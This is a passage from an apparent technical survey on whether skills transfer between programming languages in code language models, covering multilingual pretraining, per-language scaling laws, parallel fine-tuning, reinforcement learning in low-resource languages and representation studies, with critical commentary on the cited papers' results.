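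Athiwaratkun and colleagues at Amazon ran the cleanest of the early comparisons. They trained separate models on Python, Java and JavaScript, with 210 billion tokens each, and a mixed model on all 630 billion tokens. They did this at four sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Because the mixed model was trained on as much Python as the Python model, the experiment tests whether adding two languages helps or harms the first. It doesn't show how best to divide a fixed amount of training among languages, since the mixed model had three times as much training overall.

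At 125 and 672 million parameters, the single-language models did better than the mixed model in some languages, including Python. From 2.7 billion parameters up, the mixed model passed more tests than the best single-language model in every language tested. Its advantage was largest in languages that none of the models had deliberately been trained on, such as PHP, and noticeable in Java and JavaScript. In Python, the mixed model and the Python model were nearly identical. On a separate set of maths problems at 13 billion parameters, the Python model solved 20.2% within 100 tries, against 13.4% for the mixed model, while in Java the mixed model led by about three points.

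These gains need not come from transfer in the strict sense. Athiwaratkun and colleagues point out that files in one language often contain pieces of another, which they call spillover. A Python web application, for example, may hold whole passages of JavaScript inside text strings, and sorting files by extension doesn't remove them. Spillover would explain why the Python model could write some JavaScript, and why the Java and JavaScript models, whose files contain little Python, scored close to zero in Python. On this account, as in the coverage explanation, the mixed model was good at JavaScript partly because it was trained on more JavaScript, spread across three kinds of file.

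One of the team's results is harder to explain by spillover. The Java model could write hardly any Python, but its pass@1 on Java problems rose from 20% to 36% when the researchers put a working Python solution before each problem in the prompt. It could follow enough of the Python to use the logic. The same model still did badly when asked to translate Java into Python. Knowing the language of the answer mattered far more than knowing the language of the hint.

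### A scaling law for each language

Yang and colleagues varied the languages much more systematically. They trained over 1,000 models from scratch, which took the equivalent of 336,000 hours on an Nvidia H800 chip. The first 420 runs each used a single language. There were seven languages, ten model sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, and six amounts of data from 2 to 64 billion tokens. To each language the team fitted a curve of this form:

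L(N, D) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L_∞

L is the loss on code the model has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. N_c and D_c are constants that set the scale of the first two terms. The exponents α_N and α_D determine how quickly those terms shrink as the model or the dataset grows. L_∞, the irreducible loss, would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data.

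*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey that covers the same experiments, lists the fitted values:

| Language | α_N (model size) | α_D (data) | L_∞ (irreducible loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.321 | 1.350 | 0.288 |
| Java | 0.447 | 1.129 | 0.397 |
| Rust | 0.643 | 1.297 | 0.397 |
| Go | 0.845 | 1.149 | 0.414 |
| TypeScript | 0.439 | 1.303 | 0.518 |
| JavaScript | 0.692 | 1.247 | 0.554 |
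| Python | 0.221 | 1.217 | 0.566 |

Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can be sure what a programmer will choose, such as whether to call a variable `total` or `result`. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, Python's floor of 0.566 means that a perfect model would give the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 57%, compared with 75% in C#. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to Python's flexibility. Python doesn't require declared types and programmers write it in many styles, whereas C# has strict types and consistent naming conventions.

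A high loss floor doesn't mean that Python is harder to write correctly, because the loss is an average per token and a wordy language contains many tokens that are easy to predict. The Java version of the word-counting function shown earlier needs three import lines, a class and several closing braces, which lower the average without making the algorithm easier. A Python program could therefore have a higher loss per token than its Java equivalent but no more uncertainty in total.

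The fitted exponents don't support the claim by Yang and colleagues that interpreted languages, Python above all, have larger exponents than compiled ones such as Rust, and so benefit more from larger models and more data. Python has the smallest model-size exponent of the seven languages, and its data exponent is below Rust's. According to the formula, doubling the size of a model shrinks the model-size term by 14% in Python and by 44% in Go. A term that shrinks slowly may leave more to gain from very large models, but that is a different claim from the paper's. In all seven languages, the data term shrinks faster than the model-size term, falling by more than half each time the data doubles.

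### Mixing two languages

The next experiment, mentioned earlier, compares a second pass over the same 64 billion tokens of one language (the baseline) with adding 64 billion tokens of another. It effectively tests what to do when code in one language runs out. Seven languages give 21 pairs and seven baselines, or 28 mixtures.

JavaScript and Python make a good example. A model that trained on JavaScript twice had a loss of 0.5424 on new JavaScript. Replacing the second pass with Python reduced this to 0.5126. The gain is

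(0.5424 − 0.5126) / 0.5424 = 5.5%

With mixed training, the probability the model gave the correct JavaScript token rose from about 58.1% to about 59.9%. On new Python, the same mixed model, which trained on JavaScript in place of a second pass over the Python data, had a loss of 0.7613. This is 1.1% worse than the 0.7528 of a model that trained on Python twice.

Anyone who looks these figures up should know that the paper contains two slips. The formula for the gain subtracts the baseline from the mixture, so improvements would come out negative, although the text treats them as positive. And the main table prints the losses in a different order from its column headings. The percentages are in the right place, and they match the losses once these are put back in order, as here:

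| Language tested | Loss after two passes | Change when Python replaces the second pass | Best partner | Change with best partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.753 | – | Java | −1.4% |
| Java | 0.903 | −6.0% | C# | −20.6% |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | −5.5% | Python | −5.5% |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | −4.2% | Python | −4.2% |
| C# | 0.346 | −3.8% | Python | −3.8% |
| Go | 0.433 | −4.8% | Python | −4.8% |
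| Rust | 0.395 | −3.9% | JavaScript | −4.2% |

Six of the seven languages gained from every partner. Python gained only from Java and did between 1% and 2.7% worse with each of the others, with the largest drop from Rust. The effects are small, and the paper gives a single loss value for each mixture with no margin of error, so Python's drops in particular could be partly noise. The Amazon experiment is consistent with them, though, since Python gained least there too.

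The 20.6% gain for Java is the paper's most striking number and probably its least reliable. Java's loss after two passes, 0.903, is more than twice the floor the team fitted for it, while the two are much closer in every other language. Something seems to have gone wrong with that baseline or with the Java test data, and every gain for Java is measured against that baseline. The floors are only rough estimates of the minimum loss, since JavaScript's loss of 0.542 is already below its floor of 0.554.

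Without the suspicious Java row, the results give little support to Yang and colleagues' conclusion that languages with similar syntax help each other most. Their main example is Java and C#, but C# gained only 1.9% from Java and twice as much from Python. TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added, gained more from Python than from JavaScript. Python was the best partner for four of the six other languages, although it isn't especially similar to any of them.

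It is unclear why Python is such a good partner. Spillover could explain it if Python files contain more of other languages than files in those languages contain of Python. Python's relationship to English may also play a part. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, looked for a central language in the internal representations of three code models and found none that was central for every purpose. They suggest that Python is distinctive because it is close to English descriptions. They studied finished models, so their evidence can't show whether this closeness makes Python useful in training.

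Work on human languages also suggests that resemblance is a poor guide to transfer. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) measured transfer among ten languages and found it between families as well as within them, with widely varying strength. Earlier scaling laws for multilingual text were based on the assumption that languages help one another only within a family.

### What the baseline leaves out

The experiment compared old JavaScript with new Python, but didn't test 64 billion tokens of new JavaScript, which would very likely have been better than either. A developer with plenty of new code in one language therefore can't conclude from these results that it should replace some of it with code in another language.

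*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) examines repetition using human languages, subject areas and quality levels instead of programming languages. It confirms that repeated data yields diminishing returns, which makes a repeated baseline easier to beat. It also finds that a model can train on scarce data many more times when the mixture includes other data, because the other data reduces memorisation. A developer short of Julia code could therefore both repeat the Julia and add Python, which the two-language experiment treated as alternatives.

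The second language may instead help merely because it adds different text. Yang and colleagues report no run with English prose as the partner, which would have tested this. However, JavaScript gained 5.5% from Python but only 1.3% from Go, so the partner's content must matter to some extent.

For the single-language runs, the team used a corpus in which Python programs had counterparts in the other languages. If the mixing experiment used the same corpus, a model trained on JavaScript and then Python may have seen some of the same programs twice, once in each language. This would still be transfer, but translated programs are much less common in ordinary GitHub code.

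The experiment applies most naturally to low-resource languages, since these are the ones that run out of data. But all seven languages it tested are high-resource, and 64 billion tokens is far more than anyone could collect in Racket. Yang and colleagues say that a partner language can significantly help low-resource languages, but they also list such languages among the things they have not explored. One would expect larger gains where the model has less to start from, but these results don't show how large.

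A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more working programs. In the Amazon experiment, the mixed models had a higher loss in every language than the single-language models but passed more tests. PolyCoder likewise predicted Python worse than CodeParrot but solved more HumanEval problems. Loss gives equal weight to every token, including comments and variable names that don't affect whether a program runs. A much lower loss usually comes with more passed tests, but a loss only a few per cent lower could come with more or fewer. The mixing experiment reports only losses, so it doesn't show whether the extra Python would have led to more working JavaScript programs.

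Mixing languages seems to hurt performance on some tasks. *Leveraging Language Models for Log Statement Generation in Multilingual Scenarios* (2026) studies models that add log statements, the lines that record what a program is doing. The training data consisted of 24,000 examples in each of five languages, and training on one language at a time gave better results overall than training on the mixture. Programmers in different languages put log statements in different places and word them differently, so what a model learns from Java may be wrong in Python. The dataset is tiny by pretraining standards, so the result may not hold for pretraining.

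### Training on programs next to their translations

Training files are usually in random order, so a model rarely sees the same program in two languages side by side. Yang and colleagues tested an alternative they call parallel pairing, which puts each program immediately before its translation in a single document. Their data combined 900 billion tokens of code, in which Python programs had equivalents in the six other languages, with 100 billion tokens of English. They trained one set of models on files in random order and another on the paired documents, with model sizes from 0.2 to 7 billion parameters. *Parallel-SFT*, by Wu and colleagues, uses parallel programs during fine-tuning instead.

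Every pair in the training data had Python on one side, so no Java program, for example, was paired with its Go equivalent. This made it possible to test whether the models could translate between languages that had only been paired with Python. Three engineers picked 50 Python files from GitHub, and human annotators rewrote each in the six other languages. The seven languages give 42 translation directions, for a total of 2,100 test cases.

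Pairing reduced the loss on the 12 directions involving Python, as one would expect, but also on the 30 directions the models had not been trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model uses Python as a bridge, internally going from Java to Python to Go. The losses can't confirm this, because a model might equally have learned a general rule that the second program in a document does the same thing as the first, and applied it to a new combination of languages it already knew. In either case the model transferred something, because no training document paired Java with Go.

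For writing new programs from a description, the benefit is doubtful. These are the pass@1 scores of the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Language | Files shuffled | Programs paired | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 34.2% | 26.2% | −7.9 |
| Java | 14.6% | 32.3% | +17.7 |
| JavaScript | 36.0% | 37.3% | +1.3 |
| TypeScript | 40.3% | 40.3% | 0 |
| C# | 37.3% | 32.9% | −4.4 |
| Average | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.3 |

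Yang and colleagues call pairing the best way to organise the data, based on the average score across languages, but the whole gain comes from Java. Across the other four languages, the average fell by 2.8 points at this size. It also fell in the two smallest models, and rose by less than half a point in the model with 3 billion parameters. Java also stood out in the shuffled model's results. That model solved 37% of problems in C# but under 15% in Java, although the two languages are similar. Pairing may have fixed a problem specific to the Java data, such as the way the model laid out its answers. The results are good evidence that training on translations makes a model better at translating, but weak evidence that it makes the model better at programming.

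### Choosing the mixture

The last experiment used the earlier results to decide how much of each language a model should train on. Yang and colleagues extended their formula to mixtures by averaging each language's exponents and irreducible loss according to its share of the data. They then replaced the number of tokens with an effective number that includes a bonus for languages that help each other:

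D_x = D × (1 + γ Σ p_i p_j τ_ij)

Here D is the total number of tokens, p_i and p_j are the shares of two different languages, τ_ij is the benefit between them measured in the mixing experiment, and γ sets the overall strength of the effect. The sum runs over all pairs. Because the formula multiplies the shares, a pair counts for more when its two shares are balanced. Two languages at 50% each give a product of 0.25, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.09.

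The team then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 350 billion tokens of code and 50 billion tokens of English. One used 50 billion tokens of each programming language. The other used more Python, less Rust and Go, and balanced amounts of JavaScript and TypeScript and of Java and C#. The second model had better average scores in code generation and translation, and its scores did not fall much in any language.

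The mixing experiment supports giving Python a larger share, since Python gains little from other languages and they gain a good deal from Python. The paper's own reasons are weaker. It cites Python's high data exponent, which is only the fifth highest of the seven, and it cuts Rust's share because Rust saturates quickly, although Rust's data exponent is higher than Python's. The emphasis on pairing Java with C# depends on the suspect Java baseline. An equal split is also a weak comparison, because public code is very unevenly divided among languages. A mixture proportional to the available code would have been more realistic. The result shows that some uneven mixture beats an even one at one model size.

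The quality of the data may matter more than the proportions. *UltraData-Code* (2026) reports on models given further pretraining on 100 billion tokens of code in 11 languages. With the least processed of three grades of data, the models averaged 27.0% and 18.2% on two benchmarks. With code chosen by a filter that adjusts its criteria to each language, they averaged 47.0% and 27.2%. Adding synthetic training material raised the averages to 57.1% and 39.5%. The total number of tokens was the same each time. The scores measure whether the programs work, so they are more informative than small changes in loss. However, filtering discards code, and low-resource languages have little of it.

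## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one language, tested in others

It is hard to say where a model's skill in a language came from in pretraining, because the data mixes many languages and files in one often contain pieces of another. For a cleaner test, researchers can train a pretrained model further in Python alone and compare its Ruby scores before and after. Any gain in Ruby must come from the Python training. The model has already seen plenty of Ruby in pretraining, so the test shows only whether it can use a skill newly learned in one language in another.

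### Plain transfer mostly fails

In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter general model that Meta released in 2024, on 6,617 Codeforces problems and tested the results on 377 others. The target languages were Go, PHP and Ruby, which ranked 15th, 16th and 25th in the TIOBE index of language popularity in December 2025. For each target, they trained one model in that language and ten in other languages, including Python, C++, Java and Lua.

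Training in the target language raised the score steadily. Training in another language, averaged over the ten languages, helped little and sometimes left the score lower than it started, which is called negative transfer. To rule out an effect of Llama's earlier tuning on human preferences, the team repeated the experiment from the base model with their own fine-tuning and again found weak transfer.

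Each problem consists of an English description and sample inputs and outputs, so the problems were the same whichever language the model wrote in. All the models therefore had the same practice in algorithms. If that practice had mainly improved a general ability to solve problems, Ruby scores should have risen after training in Python. Either most of the improvement was in handling Python, or the new problem-solving skill was somehow tied to Python.

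### Older studies that found transfer

Earlier results were more encouraging. Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, fine-tuned CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter code model, 58 times, each time for one task in one language. They then tested each version in between 11 and 43 languages. The tasks were to recognise programs that do the same thing (clone detection), repair damaged code, predict whether a program compiles, and label the algorithms a program uses. These are the average scores, on scales from 0 to 1:

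| Task | Fine-tuned in the test language | Fine-tuned in another language | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Code repair | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Error detection | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Labelling algorithms | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Fine-tuning CodeT5 in another language worked far better than not fine-tuning it, and for labelling algorithms it worked nearly as well as fine-tuning in the test language. But without fine-tuning, CodeT5 had never been trained on these tasks. It scored 0.01 at labelling algorithms, probably because it hadn't learned the labels, which it could learn from examples in any language. Much of the gain therefore came from learning the task itself. Three of the four tasks also require only classification, and the team scored code repair by textual overlap instead of running the repaired programs.

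The study is more informative about which languages help one another. Of the six languages common to all four tasks, Kotlin was the best to train on and C++ was the worst, even though CodeT5's pretraining had not included Kotlin. Some related languages worked well together, such as Ruby with Crystal and Lisp with Scheme, but in clone detection the best training language for COBOL was Haskell, which hardly resembles it. A ranking model that used many features of each language pair predicted the best partners better than the languages' family tree did. The most useful features were shared keywords and names.

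*Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) tested a much larger model, StarCoderBase, which has 15.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on Java or Python improved its performance in Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript, particularly when the languages were related. The data consisted of about 9,000 pairs of code and descriptions in six languages. StarCoderBase had been trained to continue files rather than follow instructions, so this fine-tuning too may partly have taught it to respond to a description by writing code.

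This would reconcile the older findings with the failure in Llama. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already write a program on request in Go or Ruby, so training in Python could only make it better at a familiar task, and that improvement did not carry over to other languages.

### The missing translations

Wu and colleagues blame the failure on a difference between code and human language. A multilingual model fine-tuned for a task in English can often do the same task in German without any German examples. Researchers commonly credit translations in the pretraining data, which show the model that two sentences mean the same thing. The team cites a count of over 30 million such pairs, found in 0.34% of the training data of PaLM, a Google language model. Documents that aren't translations of each other also help, because people write about the same world in every language.

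Programming languages have much less parallel text than natural languages, and their vocabularies match much less well. A source file rarely contains the same program in two languages, and programmers use different languages for different jobs, so a Python script for training a language model seldom has a counterpart in Ruby. Most English words have a German equivalent, but a programming language without classes has no equivalent of Java's keywords for them.

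In programming contests, thousands of people solve the same problem in different languages. CodeNet, one of the datasets that Baltaji and colleagues used, holds about 14 million submissions in 55 languages. Public code as a whole rarely includes the same program in several languages, so missing translations could plausibly explain poor transfer, but this needs a direct test. If they are the cause, adding translations should improve transfer more than adding languages alone does.

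### Fine-tuning on parallel programs

To make that comparison, Wu and colleagues collected 3,111 contest and interview problems with Python solutions, and had Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, translate the solutions into other programming languages. About 57% of the translations passed the problems' tests, and the team discarded the rest. This left about 6.2 million programs, an average of 181 per problem in each language.

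They then took Tulu 3's fine-tuning data, a general collection of 939,000 examples, and replaced its 142,000 coding examples with an equal number of their own. They compared three ways of choosing these:

| Mixture | Problems covered in each language | Solutions per problem in each language |
|---|---|---|
| one language | 3,111 | about 46 |
| eight languages, not parallel | about 390 | about 46 |
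| eight languages, parallel | 3,111 | about 6 |

All three mixtures cover the same problems with the same total number of solutions. The non-parallel mixture includes eight languages, but each problem appears in only one of them. Any advantage of the parallel mixture must therefore come from having the same problems solved in several languages. None of the mixtures included Go, PHP or Ruby. Yang and colleagues' parallel pairing puts translations next to each other in one pretraining document, whereas here they are separate examples with nearly identical instructions.

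The team fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on each mixture, then applied reinforcement learning in C++ or Python. With C++ as the training language, the non-parallel mixture led to higher scores in Go, PHP and Ruby than the one-language mixture, and the parallel mixture led to the highest scores throughout training. The parallel mixture also gave the best transfer with Python, while adding languages alone helped less consistently. The parallel mixture's advantage also held for pass@8. In a separate analysis, the parallel mixture brought the model's internal representations of equivalent programs closer together.

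Wu and colleagues also tested the languages that were in the eight-language mixtures, such as Java and Lua. On average over seven languages, parallel fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in Python beat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the target language itself. The researchers suggest that models may learn more effectively in languages they know well, as multilingual models do in English.

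However, that comparison changes both the fine-tuning data and the language used for reinforcement learning. The model trained in the target language had been fine-tuned on code in that language only, while the other had been fine-tuned on code in eight. The advantage could come entirely from the better fine-tuning, in which case reinforcement learning in Java after parallel fine-tuning might have beaten both. The team reports a similar check only for Python, where it compared the two eight-language mixtures. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning in Python, the parallel version solved 12.4% of the Python test problems and the non-parallel version 12.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Parallel programs did no measurable harm in the training language, but this result doesn't show what would have happened in Java.

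Those scores also show that Llama-3.1-8B was weak, solving only about one contest problem in eight even in Python. It is old and small, and it doesn't reason at length before answering. Wu and colleagues expect the benefit to persist in larger reasoning models and coding agents, but they tested neither.

They also concede that for writing programs, transfer is "primarily a scientific question". Anyone who wants a model that is better at Ruby can train it on the same problems and ask for solutions in Ruby. Transfer matters more in practice for tasks where the training data is in a particular language. As an example of such a task, the team trained models to judge whether a contestant's program was correct, which requires real submissions. There were plenty in C++ and Python but only about 1,000 to 1,500 each in Go, PHP and Ruby, too few to train on. Parallel fine-tuning improved transfer on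 this task too.

### Training in the rare language itself

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues reward a model based only on what its program prints, so they can reuse problems written for one language in another. Many existing problems need rewriting first. For example, one in a well-known Python collection requires a function `is_not_prime(n)` and checks that `is_not_prime(10)` returns `True`. A language model rewrites this as a request for a program that reads a number and prints `True` or `False`. The new test supplies the input `10` and checks that the output is `True`, which works for Fortran as well as for Python.

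For each language, the researchers also add a short instruction to the prompt. For Lua, it only names the version to use. For R, which has several ways to read input, it shows one that works. For OCaml and Fortran, the researchers showed faulty programs to OpenAI's o3, asked what misconceptions about the language the programs revealed, and put o3's advice in the training prompt. Setting up each of these two languages took about an hour.

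The team trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 5,369 Codeforces problems, with a separate model for each language. They tested the models, without the added advice, on 499 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which they chose to avoid overlap with the training problems. The scores below are pass@1, in per cent.

| Model | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
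| Qwen3 4B, after | 23 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 11 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 25 | 25 | 19 | 7 | 17 |
| Qwen3 32B, without this training | 22 | 26 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, without this training | 25 | 22 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

In Lua, Julia and R, the trained 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched or beat general models four to nine times its size. In Fortran, its score rose from zero to 17%. Its gains were smaller on MultiPL-E, a set of HumanEval problems translated into other languages, at between five and eight points. The solutions to those problems are short functions, and the model could already solve about half of them.

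Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 34% of the same contest problems in Python, so a lack of algorithmic knowledge can't explain its score of 1% in OCaml. The researchers had another model classify the errors in its OCaml programs. Training reduced the share with syntax errors from 55% to 35% and the share that misused built-in functions from 60% to 32%. The share with logical flaws rose from 18% to 25%, probably because these flaws are easier to spot in a program that is otherwise sound. Much of the algorithmic skill seems to have been available in OCaml before training, but the model's poor command of the language obscured it.

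Learning from a stronger model worked less well than reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 1,987 Fortran solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at a cost of $96. Qwen's score rose from 0% to 3%, compared with 15% after reinforcement learning. Sonnet scored only 12%, and the team did not use the tests to remove its wrong answers. Reinforcement learning did not improve Qwen3 1.7B or Llama 3.2 3B, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

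### Translating the data instead

Some of the same researchers had tried another solution to the shortage of data. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiPL-T, which turns Python functions into training examples for rarer languages. The researchers selected 133,168 documented functions from The Stack and had a model write tests for each. StarCoderBase then generated many candidate translations of each function into Julia, Lua, OCaml, R or Racket. A small compiler translated the tests, and the team kept only the programs that passed them.

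The method works even if the translating model is poor at the target language. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues later reported that about 30% of the functions yielded a working translation within 50 to 100 attempts. Keeping only the translations that pass the tests still gives tens of thousands of reliable examples. Cassano and colleagues found that examples written by the 15-billion-parameter StarCoderBase improved even Code Llama models with 34 and 70 billion parameters. Simpler methods had failed, because training longer on the existing code in a rare language could make a model worse, and unchecked programs written by a model were too poor to learn from.

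The title refers to knowledge transfer, but in this method people do the transfer by translating the training data. If a model improves at Racket after training on new Racket code, that is evidence that coverage of the language in the training data matters. The method also needs a test translator for each language and handles only simple Python data types. *Agnostics* avoids both restrictions.

In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write Julia and Ballerina, a language for network services that is nearly absent from pretraining data. They first fine-tuned the model on fewer than 1,000 programs per language, written mostly by stronger models and checked by tests. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 500 problems chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard.

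| Qwen3-8B | Julia, short functions | Julia, contest problems | Ballerina, short functions | Ballerina, contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 44.0% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| after fine-tuning | 57.9% | 18.8% | 56.0% | 9.9% |
| after reinforcement learning | 68.6% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 25.0% |

In Julia, fine-tuning on a few hundred examples cut the share of programs that failed to compile from 46% to under 1%, while the share that ran but printed the wrong answer rose from 2.5% to 28%. In Ballerina, reinforcement learning on contest problems then lowered the score on short functions by six points, so training on one kind of problem can hurt performance on another even within the same language.

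The choice of problems mattered a great deal. With problems of random difficulty, reinforcement learning raised the Julia score on short functions to only 52.2%, below the score after fine-tuning alone. Samaraweera and colleagues put their total cost at $54, against $320 for *Agnostics*, and their contest score in Julia is 14 points higher. But the comparison favours them because stronger models wrote their fine-tuning examples. The paper also gives inconsistent values for several figures. Elsewhere it reports a starting score of 28.3% for short Julia functions and a final score of 63.5%. The improvement is large by any of these figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

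Giagnorio and colleagues reused a model's instruction tuning for new languages such as Gleam. They continued pretraining a base model on the little Gleam code available, then added the changes that instruction tuning had made to the original base model's weights. Across languages and models, this raised pass@1 over the further-pretrained model by 12% on average and by up to 33%. The model still had to learn Gleam from Gleam code, but the ability to follow instructions carried over to languages in which it had almost no instruction examples.

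### What direct training does to other languages

*Agnostics* also contains one of the best tests of negative transfer, because Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tested models trained in Lua, Julia or R in the other two languages and in Python. These are the average changes in percentage points:

| Model | Language trained in | Other two rare languages | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +9.7 | −3.9 | −1.1 |
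| Qwen3 8B | +13.3 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | +2.4 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.4 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +5.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

The paper states that the training does not lower performance in other languages. That is roughly true of Python and of the last three models, but not of Qwen3. After training in Lua, the smaller Qwen model fell from 10% to 3% in R and from 10% to 6.6% in Julia. Scores from repeated Lua runs differed by about three points, so chance may explain many of the smaller changes, but it is unlikely to explain a seven-point loss. The Qwen models' scores in rare languages also fell in all twelve comparisons.

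Python may have been less affected because the models were already much better at it. R, which has awkward rules for reading input, suffered most in both Qwen models, and after thousands of practice attempts in Lua, a model may carry Lua's conventions into R. In DeepSeek Coder, by contrast, training in Lua raised the Julia score from 4.8% to 8.6%, almost as much as training in Julia did. Unlike Qwen3, DeepSeek Coder had never been through reinforcement learning, so the training may have taught it a general approach to contest problems, which would help in any language.

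These losses are a drawback of training a separate model for each language. A company that serves programmers in twenty languages wants one model and would presumably train it in all of them together, which the *Agnostics* reward makes easy to set up. But the reward can't supply the missing examples for tasks such as judging, reviewing or repairing existing code, so parallel fine-tuning is more useful for those.

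### Showing the model a solution in another language

A model can also benefit from another language without further training if the prompt contains a solution in that language. In *Across Programming Language Silos*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models the 164 HumanEval problems in one of five languages, together with a correct solution in another. Three multilingual models of about 7 billion parameters improved by 12.8 points on average, from 55.3% to 68.1%. Two models specialised in Python, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, gained only 3.1 points, from 20.1%. Their Python scores fell by 2.8 points when the prompt included a correct solution in another language.

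Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied training data to use knowledge from other languages. The Phi models are also much smaller, at 1.3 billion parameters, so part of the difference may be due to size. In a more realistic test with 13 languages, where a search tool picked three programs to show the model, the multilingual models gained 11.7 points and the Phi models 1.0. The multilingual models still gained 9.3 points when comments were removed from the retrieved code, so most of the benefit came from the code itself. Java programs were nearly twice as helpful as Python ones, although both languages are prominent in the models' training data.

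The multilingual models failed on almost a third of the problems even when given a correct solution. The solution supplied the algorithm, so they only had to express it in the requested language. The language itself was a large part of the difficulty, as it was in the OCaml programs from *Agnostics*.

### Does negative transfer persist in larger models?

Results from the two Qwen models suggest that negative transfer may shrink as models get larger. The larger model gained more in the language it was trained on and lost about half as much in the other rare languages. But this compares only two sizes in one family. The smaller DeepSeek, Phi and SmolLM3 models lost nothing on average, so a model's earlier training must matter as well.

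Larger models have been studied only with other kinds of test. Baltaji and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 three worked examples in one language before asking for a function in another. Wu and colleagues note that this often led to worse results than giving no examples. The examples solved other problems, so they could mislead the model about the language without helping with the algorithm. When Zhu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model one retrieved program in another language, its score rose by 9.1 points from 72.3%. A large model can therefore benefit from relevant code in another language and still be distracted by irrelevant code.

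None of these studies used reinforcement learning in a single language on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Such an experiment on a current general model would be more informative than another on Llama-3.1, but it would need to test languages in which the model still makes many mistakes. If the model already solves nearly every test problem in Go and Ruby, training in Python can't raise those scores much, and unchanged scores would provide little evidence about transfer.

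## Studies of the model's interior: do programming languages share a representation

Reinforcement learning in one language did little to improve Llama's coding in others, perhaps because of how the model stores programs. If it represents what a program does separately from the syntax that expresses it, training in Python could improve the shared part, which would improve its Ruby too. If it instead stores a separate version of each algorithm for each language, training in Python would leave the Ruby version unchanged. Several teams have looked for a shared representation, mostly by checking whether programs that do the same thing in different languages produce similar activity inside the model.

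### How to compare two programs inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Averaging these lists over all the tokens in a program gives one list, or vector, that represents the program at that layer.

The usual way to compare two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

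cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The fraction equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for a made-up example. Here the first number is the same for all code, the second depends on what the program does, and the third depends on the language:

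| Program | Vector | Similarity to the Python word counter |
|---|---|---|
| Python word counter | (10, 1, 2) | 1 |
| Java word counter | (10, 1, −2) | 0.92 |
| Python sorter | (10, −1, 2) | 0.98 |
| Java sorter | (10, −1, −2) | 0.90 |

Even the Java sorter, which differs in both task and language, has a similarity of 0.90 to the Python word counter, so a high value means little by itself. A more informative test is to search a pool for the program most similar to the Python word counter. In a pool of Java programs, the Java word counter correctly ranks first. If the pool also contains Python programs, the Python sorter ranks first instead, because language affects these vectors more than the task does.

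### Language can drown out function

*Language Agnostic Code Embeddings* (Utpala, Gu and Chen, 2023) found this pattern in real models. The study covered five small models of a kind used mainly for searching and classifying code. Its retrieval score is 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. One model, CodeT5+, scored 89.5 when the pool held only programs in the target language. The score fell to 49.0 when the pool held several languages, and to 29.9 when those languages included the language of the query.

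The team then tried to remove the effect of language. The simplest method subtracts each language's average vector from the vectors of its programs. In the example above, the averages are (10, 0, 2) for Python and (10, 0, −2) for Java, and subtracting them makes the vectors of the two word counters identical. A more elaborate method raised CodeT5+'s lowest score from 29.9 to 41.7. It needed only unrelated programs in each language, not translations, and 100 per language were enough for a clear improvement.

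A score of 89.5 means that CodeT5+ represents what a program does in much the same way in different languages, although the language itself affects the representation more. Wu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that code models share little between languages, but that describes only part of the result.

### The search for a central language

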